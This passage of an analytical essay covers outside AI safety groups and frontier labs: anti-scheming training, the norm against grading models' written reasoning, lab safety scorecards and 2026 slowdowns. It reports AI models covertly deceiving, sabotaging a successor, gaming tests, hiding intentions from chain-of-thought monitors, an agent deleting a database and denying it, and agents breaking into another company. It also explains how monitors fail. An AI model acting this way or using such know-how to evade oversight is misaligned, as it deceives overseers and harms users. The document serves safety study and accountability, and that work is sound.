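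They then tried the model on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and contained more than 180 scenarios. In one, the model was assigned an impossible software fix, and the team checked whether it claimed success. In another, it recorded readings that exceeded a limit and came under pressure to falsify the log. The team fixed its list of principles about a month into the project and did not revise it after seeing test results, which would have tailored the principles to the tests.

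OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) give these results for the two models:

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentioned being tested, before | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning that mentioned being tested, after | 4.5% | 5.5% |

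The thirtyfold drop in covert actions is impressive given how narrow the training tasks were. The count was also conservative, because people read the reasoning behind every flagged case and kept only those where the model had plainly decided to deceive. A looser count would have roughly doubled the figures, according to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the project from October 2025.

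### Did the models just notice the test?

The last two rows of the table make the other results harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to be honest only during tests will get the same score as one that has learned to be honest in general. The researchers checked whether this mattered by editing o3's reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

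The runs in which o3 mentioned being tested can't explain the whole improvement. They made up only 4.5% of runs after training, while its rate of covert actions fell by more than 12 percentage points. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also tried the training on conversations modeled on real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI measured this one differently, but a reduction of about half is much less reassuring than a thirtyfold one.

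The training also wasn't the main source of the awareness. When OpenAI separately trained a model only to make it more capable, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, mentioned it in 54% of Apollo's tests by the strictest measure.

The researchers also trained o4-mini to want to secretly sabotage its successor, then applied the new training. This suppressed most of the sabotage, though they could still provoke some. In a few cases the model announced that it would sabotage the successor, did so, and emailed people about it. Further training in coding, with more than 100 times as much computing power, raised the rate of covert actions only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

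All of this work addressed the easy version of the problem, because nobody had made the models try to resist the training. Apollo judged the method insufficient for future models.

### After the experiment

OpenAI did not say in its announcement that it would use the method in its products, and it did not report doing so in either of its two later posts on joint work with Apollo. It had separately trained GPT-5 to deceive users less, so it may have used some of the same ideas. OpenAI also added two forms of scheming, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards, to its safety framework as research topics. It included the new tests in a trial where labs evaluated each other's models.

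Follow-up research weakened confidence in the original result. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that o3 had increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight as it became more capable, and that its ordinary alignment training had not eliminated this. In the impossible coding task, the share of runs with such reasoning fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the falsified log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct almost disappeared too. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest in that test or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

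That July, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presented a way to study this without relying on what a model writes about itself. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that its grader rewarded one style of code while OpenAI's leaders preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the style it associated with the grader 80% of the time, and the second used that same style 30% of the time, the 50-point gap would show how far the model sided with the grader.

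The gap grew during o3's training. The same happened when the choice was between honesty and finishing a task. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise or falsified a report depended much more on which it believed the grader would reward. The experiment shows why a good score on an honesty test is weak evidence of honesty. It doesn't show that the 2025 method failed, because these versions of o3 had not yet had safety training.

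### Apollo's investors

Apollo began as a nonprofit project and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as OpenAI's business. It said demand for its work was growing faster than it could meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, but philanthropists still pay for its governance work and some of its research. A separate product team is building tools to monitor AI coding agents.

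Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first, and the second is for when the board expands. But Apollo plans to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, and the labs it evaluates fit that description. It hasn't said whether labs pay for its tests. Even if they don't, its investors now have a reason to want the labs as customers, which is the dependence Apollo warned about in 2023.

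### Safer, better and easier to sell

A model that lies about finishing its work is a bad product, so any method that prevents this makes the model easier to sell as well as safer. In one case that Hobbhahn described to 80,000 Hours, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database and then denied it, and Replit's chief executive had to apologize publicly. The dual-use objection to much technical safety work is that tools for understanding or controlling a model can also help a lab build more capable models and earn more from them, which speeds up the race that worried the safety organization.

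The commercial motive gives labs a reason to adopt the work, but it may end before misalignment is solved. Hobbhahn expects companies to find out how much misalignment they can get away with, because the problem is hard and the systems are very valuable. Customers will complain about a deleted database but not about a model that successfully deceives them, which is the kind of model Apollo fears most.

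The dispute over Goodfire is about whether this trade is worthwhile. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers who can find the internal activity behind a lie may be able to detect or suppress it, but they might also use that knowledge to strengthen a model's skills. Alfour called Goodfire a startup that uses interpretability for capabilities.

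A commenter on his essay thought this was unfair. The commenter agreed that some of Goodfire's work makes models more capable, and wished it did less of it, but said this left out a lot. The commenter argued that someone who believes interpretability makes systems both better and safer could reasonably build such systems in the hope of replacing something worse, and wanted people to judge Goodfire by its research. Alfour replied by quoting Goodfire's stated mission, to build "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". He said he ignores companies' good intentions, because everyone has them, and looks at what they are building.

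Alfour is right that Goodfire openly aims to build more powerful systems. But whether the work is harmful on balance depends on whether labs use it mainly to find hidden problems or to improve performance, and on whether they would soon have developed it themselves. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire shows that the tools are valuable to a lab, but OpenAI could want them for either purpose. Inspect raises a milder version of the same problem, since its library includes coding and mathematics tests that a lab could use to track its progress.

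### What the labs gave up

For the joint experiment, OpenAI supplied most of the model training and computing infrastructure, gave Apollo about six months' access to reasoning it normally hides, and published evidence that its models deceive people. OpenAI is not known to have delayed a product or lost a customer over the results. Inspect required even less of the labs, and the institute's agreements leave every release decision to them.

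OpenAI would probably have worked on deception anyway, because it already had the training method and a commercial reason to use it. But Hobbhahn says Apollo's earlier findings prompted this project. Apollo also built many of the tests and insisted on checking whether the models could tell they were being tested, so OpenAI probably learned about that weakness sooner and in more detail than it would have alone.

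OpenAI kept working with Apollo through two rounds of discouraging results, and in November 2026 it agreed to let Apollo's staff work inside the company. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if Apollo's findings threatened a release.

The effect on harm is unknown because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any released model had the training. Anthropic found with its jailbreak filters that much of the work comes after the research. Outsiders can make it easier for a lab to run a test or an experiment, but they can't do much to make it easier to build the results into its products.

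## The norm against penalizing models' written reasoning

When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, they rewarded only what the models did and ignored what the models wrote while reasoning. This fits the norm that labs should not penalize models for what they write in their reasoning, which people inside and outside the labs have promoted since 2025. The norm requires labs to train models differently, not to make them less capable, so it should be one of the easier changes for a safety organization to get.

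### How a penalty can backfire

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Labs usually train such a model by rewarding good results, regardless of the reasoning. This training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent, and the model often states its plans openly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) quotes phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A second model can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious.

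Suppose a lab gives a model 10 points for each coding task it completes. An honest attempt works one time in five, while rigging the tests always works. The lab notices that the model's written reasoning sometimes includes plans to cheat, and starts taking off 9 points whenever it finds one.

| What the model does | Average points before the penalty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 2 | 2 |
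| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | 1 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 10 | 10 |

With the penalty, a model gets less reward for cheating openly than for being honest, but it gets the most for cheating without writing about it, so training will favor hidden cheating. Suppose a model cheated in 100 of every 1,000 attempts before the penalty and wrote about it in 90 of them. Afterward it still cheats in 100, but writes about it in only 30. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would think cheating had fallen by two-thirds.

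OpenAI researchers observed this pattern in practice and reported it in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025. They had a weaker model read a stronger model's reasoning during coding tasks, and it could catch far more cheating than when it saw only actions and outputs. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a little training improved the stronger model's behavior, but with more training it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

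A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when developers don't penalize it. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to questions and found that they often used a hint without mentioning it. But Korbak and colleagues argue that models can't leave everything out. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the written text because the model can't store its intermediate results anywhere else. Serious sabotage would probably require that kind of planning, though the written plan might still look harmless.

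### Who established the norm

Some safety researchers had been asking for a policy like this since 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models, and METR separately argued that month for keeping reasoning legible. The slogan came from *The Most Forbidden Technique*, in which Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, used OpenAI's results to argue that labs should never train on the signal they use to catch misbehavior.

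The position paper by Korbak and colleagues followed in July. Its two lead authors came from the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and its three senior authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the 41 authors, 23 worked at those three labs or Meta, 15 at safety organizations or universities, and three at other companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the 41. All of them signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company to anything.

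The paper's recommendations are also much milder than the slogan. It asks developers to measure how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It accepts that a lab might reasonably shape the reasoning directly if this made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. It does not recommend showing the reasoning to the public, because a lab might then feel pressure to clean it up.

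The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, has made similar recommendations, and OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was advocating for the whole industry to preserve readable reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt that any capable model can use to grade how legible and complete reasoning is.

Lab researchers therefore supplied the main experiment and more than half of the authors. Mowshowitz later described the norm as a taboo that OpenAI and Anthropic had "fought to establish", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI's new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026). Outsiders led the joint paper and made the idea memorable, but their more distinctive contribution was later checking whether the labs were following the norm.

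### Accidents at three labs

In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the change.

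If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

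Anthropic's lapses affected models it released. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to discover possible pressure on Claude Opus 4's reasoning. Later, a technical error exposed a tiny fraction of Opus 4.6's reasoning to grading near the end of training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed the 8% figure in April 2026, when it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview. Its August Risk Report discussed the subject again, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarized that section as saying that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

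Staff at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, thought Anthropic could have prevented most of this with little effort. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, they estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and building a process to catch such errors a couple of weeks. They suggested inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader saw. If 8% of episodes were faulty, a sample that size would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing them all. The earlier, tiny error would have been much harder to find this way.

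A commenter doubted that the larger error mattered, because it was confined to office work, computer use and some technical problems, where the grader should score only whether the model finished the task. Others replied that a grader that reads a plan to cheat will naturally give a lower score. Later evidence doesn't settle the question. The error also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, yet two sets of tests found no significant change in how easy the newer model was to monitor. Either the error had done little damage or the tests weren't sensitive enough to detect it.

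The Redwood staff had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of letting graders see models' reasoning during training. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs for the mistake, and found that its graders had seen the reasoning too, including in 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. It showed Redwood a draft of its findings. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about deploying the affected models.

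The reviewer's remaining worry was about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts overall, and the grader penalized it each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while OpenAI's general measure of monitorability stayed the same. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI edited its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions but kept the total amount of training secret, so outsiders can't estimate the effect well.

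### What the disclosures are worth

In one sense, the disclosures show that the norm is working, because labs that didn't care about it would have had no reason to look for these errors or publish them. Google also used its accident as evidence for the norm, and OpenAI built a detector that should prevent a repeat.

Anthropic's record is less encouraging, because the norm seems to have changed what it reports more than how carefully it trains. Anthropic knew about the problem with Opus 4 in 2025 but still made a similar mistake in several models the next year, on a much larger scale than its first technical error. The Redwood staff offer a partial excuse: Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so keeping it readable wasn't a priority. Cheng also noticed in November 2026 that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap had no goal for alignment.

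Outsiders also can't detect these errors by themselves, because they don't see what the graders are shown. A lab that never checks for the errors will therefore appear to have a perfect record. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for this didn't exist yet. This ability makes the model's reasoning less trustworthy, though it doesn't prove that Google trained on the reasoning.

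A lab can follow the rule fully and still lose readable reasoning. Training a model to give pleasant answers can also affect its written reasoning, as can training it on the output of an earlier model that had learned to leave things out. The reviewer at Redwood thought these effects might well matter more than OpenAI's small accident, and warned activists not to focus too much on accidental grading.

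### When readable reasoning becomes expensive

The first serious conflict between the norm and a lab's commercial interests came in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique called recurrent depth. The model passes information through the same block of its network several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The 2025 paper had identified this kind of hidden reasoning as a threat to monitoring.

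*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which models with hidden reasoning matched ordinary ones using 50% to 90% less computing power. If those reductions held for the largest models, a lab that gave up hidden reasoning would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same result. The norm would then start to work like a capability restriction, because a lab that followed it would have less capable models than a lab with the same computing power that didn't. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, which gives labs another reason to use it.

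Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics were relieved but still feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had called the technique an apparent violation of "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

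Monitoring got worse anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures for one range of reasoning lengths, in which Astra could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater intelligence rather than its new design or any direct pressure on the reasoning. If that is right, the outlook for monitoring is worse, because every lab is trying to make its models more intelligent.

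OpenAI had done much of what the 2025 paper asked. It measured the decline, published it, and then released the model. It also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It did not state the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether a future model exceeds it.

People at OpenAI disagree about how much of this is worth defending. Joshua Achiam thinks that any safety strategy that relies on legible reasoning will eventually fail. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, answered that this is a poor reason to break a useful tool before anyone has a replacement. Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and has since moved from the UK institute to OpenAI, wants the labs to commit jointly never to train a frontier model whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Since the move, he has said publicly that the trend worries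 him.

Training directly for readable reasoning may reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this made several models easier to monitor, though it is not yet clear whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor. Such training also deliberately puts pressure on the reasoning, which the strictest version of the norm forbids.

### A cheap norm so far

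Most of what the labs have done for the norm required little sacrifice. They have checked their graders and admitted some embarrassing errors. OpenAI's limit on recurrent depth may be the exception, but only OpenAI knows how much performance it gave up, or whether more depth would have worked.

OpenAI would probably have protected its models' reasoning without outside pressure, since its own researchers ran the main experiment and its monitoring depends on the result. Outsiders had more influence on checking whether labs followed the norm. METR asked questions about Opus 4, and Redwood's review led OpenAI to publish a fuller account of its own accident. The norm survived its first conflict with efficiency in a weakened form, and no lab has yet had to hold back a model because of it.

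When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who took part in the investigation, said that hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined it. It is unknown how much the norm helped keep that reasoning readable, since OpenAI's models might have reasoned just as openly without it.

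## Public grading of the labs and the problem of safety-washing

METR and Apollo Research need a lab's consent for most of their work. Other organizations grade the labs without their consent, using what the labs publish or testing models that anyone can use. They hope a bad grade will embarrass a lab into improving. But a lab may find it easier to look safer than to become safer, so graders must be able to recognize safety-washing.

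### Four kinds of safety-washing

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined. The classic example of greenwashing is the hotel card that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Westerveld concluded that the real aim of such gestures was often profit, and the hotels did save on laundry. Reusing a towel does help the environment a little, and the card misleads guests only if they conclude that the hotel takes good care of the environment. Safety-washing can likewise involve useful work by people who mean well.

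The simplest kind of safety-washing is a claim too vague to be wrong. A company can print "all natural" on an egg carton no matter how its hens live. "Cage-free", the pledge in Karnofsky's example, at least describes something an inspector can check. Many of the labs' safety policies are closer to "all natural". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that labs often set limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Most labs also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

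A lab can also do good work on the wrong problem. Making a chatbot less biased is worthwhile, but it won't keep an AI agent under its developer's control. If a lab calls both kinds of work "safety", people may assume that its large safety budget goes to keeping AI under control. A safety team that appears in interviews but has no power to delay a product can mislead people in the same way.

The third kind relies on tests that support less than the lab claims. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees is one example, though the company probably believed its conclusion. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a reviewer complained that labs usually left out the reasoning linking a test to the risk it was meant to measure.

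A related problem is that a model can do better on safety benchmarks just by becoming more capable. Suppose a lab measures honesty with a quiz on common misconceptions. A model that knows more facts will score higher even if it is just as willing to lie, and the lab can then present a gain in capability as progress on safety. One way to check for this is to compare many models' scores on the safety test with their scores on general capability tests. If the scores are almost perfectly correlated, the safety test adds little information.

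The last kind is a promise that the lab doesn't keep. Elon Musk's xAI committed in its safety policy to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of the policy set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, released the month after the model, left out the thresholds. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies and had not done so by the time of the study.

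California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy. This makes a firm promise slightly riskier to break, but also gives labs a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

### The Future of Life Institute's report card

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the scorecards. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public evidence on nine companies and sent each a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades for each company.

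No company has ever scored above a C+. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic led with a C, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. The overall grades since then, with scores out of 4.3 where available, are:

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
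| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small differences in letter grades matter less than they appear to. OpenAI fell to a C in July 2026 because its score was two hundredths short of a C+. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year, which may be due as much to the grading as to the company.

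All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grades, both D+. The experts also found that none of the companies had run controlled trials of how much the flagship models under review helped people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished after its own staff were already using the model widely.

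According to its two-page summary, the institute wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its demands go beyond cooperative steering, and if the index succeeded completely, it would produce a capability restriction. The institute tells Anthropic to restore the promise to pause, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

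### Better grades for weaker promises

Between the July 2025 and July 2026 editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer judged that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C to B-. The reviewers also criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments, but those companies' framework grades also rose over the year.

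This is probably because the documents improved in other ways. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, the companies published fuller policies. The reviewers liked Anthropic's detailed definitions and its provisions for outside review. Averaging may also have hidden the harshest reviewer's view. Still, someone who looked only at the grades would think the labs' commitments had become stronger, even though the most demanding commitment had been weakened.

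The index also gives companies credit for joining voluntary schemes and signing commitments. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary schemes, including whether the company signed the EU's code of practice and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Four companies had no safety framework but got some credit in that area for signing other commitments. Z.ai received a D- there, partly because it had a dedicated safety team, even though it had broken its promise to publish a framework.

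Anthropic's B+ for information sharing counts as much toward its overall average as its D+ for existential safety. Equal weighting seems strange if the main worry is a catastrophe, but it is easier to defend if the aim is to give outsiders more evidence, since they can't judge a plan they haven't seen.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the index's reviewers are already very worried about advanced AI. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, though the companies' ranking might not have changed much. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. That may be a fair complaint about some of the benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish the safety policy it had promised.

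### SaferAI's ratings of written policies

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the safety policies themselves. Its founder, Siméon Campos, described the ratings as a way to fill a gap until governments assess the labs, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. In the first round, in October 2024, Anthropic ranked first and xAI scored zero out of five.

For the 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues checked 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it treated in an exemplary way. A commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores, along with suggestions for improvement.

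Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. The researchers set an aspirational standard, so 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic was doing only a third of what it reasonably could. A better benchmark is the 51% that an imaginary company would score by copying the best existing policy on every criterion. Most companies could therefore have more than doubled their scores by adopting commitments their competitors had already published.

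The labs don't seem to have tried very hard to raise their scores. An earlier SaferAI round, published in July 2025, also used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, Meta 22% and xAI 18% in that round, each slightly higher than in the later study, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored the same in both. Five months is a short time to rewrite a policy, but copying a rival's wording is one of the easiest improvements a lab can make. Either the embarrassment didn't bother the labs much, or they thought the commitments would be hard to keep.

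The study's scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

SaferAI grades only the text of a lab's policy, which gives labs an incentive to overpromise. A lab that makes a bold promise and breaks it can outscore one that makes a modest promise and keeps it. Stelling and colleagues recognize this risk and admit that they check whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A lab could set a danger threshold far too high and still earn points for having one. The study of the White House pledges instead checked whether companies had kept their promises.

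In the one documented case of SaferAI changing a policy, it gave advice rather than a bad grade. It helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its policy, and G42 then came third of the 12 with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses the connection, and the full scoring is public, so readers can check for favoritism. But the result is hard to interpret, because a group that helps write a policy will naturally include the things it looks for when grading. Advice may have worked better than grading here, but G42 is small compared with the leading labs.

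### Gray Swan's tests of behavior

The security startup Gray Swan grades models on their behavior. Its researchers write their own tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. They keep the questions private so labs can't train on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* launched on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks. Some measure how easily an attacker can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

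The benchmark that got the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

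OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, but its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A single grade for Google would hide most of that difference, so it makes more sense to compare models than companies.

A lab can't improve these results by writing a better policy. It could improve them by making its agents more honest, but also by making them better at noticing tests, which wouldn't be a real gain. The anti-scheming experiments showed how hard it is to tell the two apart. The benchmark also covers fairly ordinary misconduct, so an agent that never cuts corners on office tasks might still be dangerous in other ways. Gray Swan is a security startup and may want the labs as customers, which would make it dependent on them, though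 less so than the outside reviewers are.

The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether the labs will respond.

### What graders can't see

Most grading depends on what labs choose to reveal. A lab that publishes 200 pages about its mediocre safeguards would probably get a better grade than one that has excellent safeguards but keeps the details secret for fear of helping attackers. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well labs protect their model weights, because labs rarely disclose enough.

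The evidence may also be getting thinner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that frontier labs were disclosing less and that independent tests didn't always confirm what developers reported. Some grading projects are also fragile. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two websites that assessed labs' safety work and provided ideas and data for the Future of Life Institute's index. As of July 2026, neither site had been updated since September 2025.

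Different graders can also reach very different results. Microsoft scored 18% in SaferAI's study but 75% in an earlier review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which compared companies with a list of recommended policies. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. These results don't contradict each other, because the graders were measuring different things, but a company can quote whichever result suits it. A company that ranks first can also get good publicity from its rank, even if its grade is only a C+.

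These scorecards do have one advantage over the chemical industry's label, which made the dirtiest members look like the cleanest. The index shows that Anthropic and xAI are not equally careful, and someone choosing between job offers might act on that.

### Did any lab act on its grade?

The best candidates for effects of public grading are small disclosures. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its whistleblowing policy. A year later, Anthropic had too. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, cited Google's greater openness about its own policy as an improvement. Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the labs.

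Tegmark is not a neutral judge, and no lab has publicly said that it changed a policy because of the index. Participation is somewhat better evidence, because five companies now answer a survey that they once showed little interest in. But five also answered the previous edition, and xAI dropped out in 2026.

The labs sacrificed little to make these changes. No lab is known to have delayed a release or given up revenue to improve a grade. The fuller safety frameworks took more work, but new laws explain them better than the grading does, since companies had to prepare to comply regardless of their grades. The cause of the whistleblowing policies is less clear. The index may have encouraged Anthropic to publish its policy, though the company already disclosed more than most of its rivals.

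Public grading also failed to stop the labs from abandoning the promises that were hardest to keep. Anthropic came first in every edition of the index, which gave it a reputation to protect, but it still dropped its promise to pause. xAI's grades got worse and it stopped answering the survey, which suggests that grading puts the least pressure on the companies that need it most.

Grading has probably done little to reduce harm so far. It may be more useful to legislators, who can see from SaferAI's work which commitments are missing and which ones at least one company already finds workable. Gray Swan's results could also matter to customers. Even a business with no interest in catastrophic risk has reason to avoid an AI agent that cheats in more than half of its runs.

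## The slowdown pledges of 2026 and what produced them

Nobody has shown that a bad grade or a critical review made a lab hold back a model. But between August and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. The order of events helps narrow down why the labs made these decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
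|---|---|
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 28 | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it is slowing work on Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause, with its largest run still on hold |
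| Early September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quits Anthropic over safety |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown |
| Late September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| November 30 | Amodei announces Anthropic's delay |

### The June order

The government imposed the first limit of the year when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Officials had decided that the model's capabilities were similar to those that triggered the restrictions on Anthropic.

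This was a capability restriction, and it kept Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. But according to Nolan, the government acted with few rules and little transparency, so a lab could not easily predict what would keep its next model on sale.

### What the employees asked for

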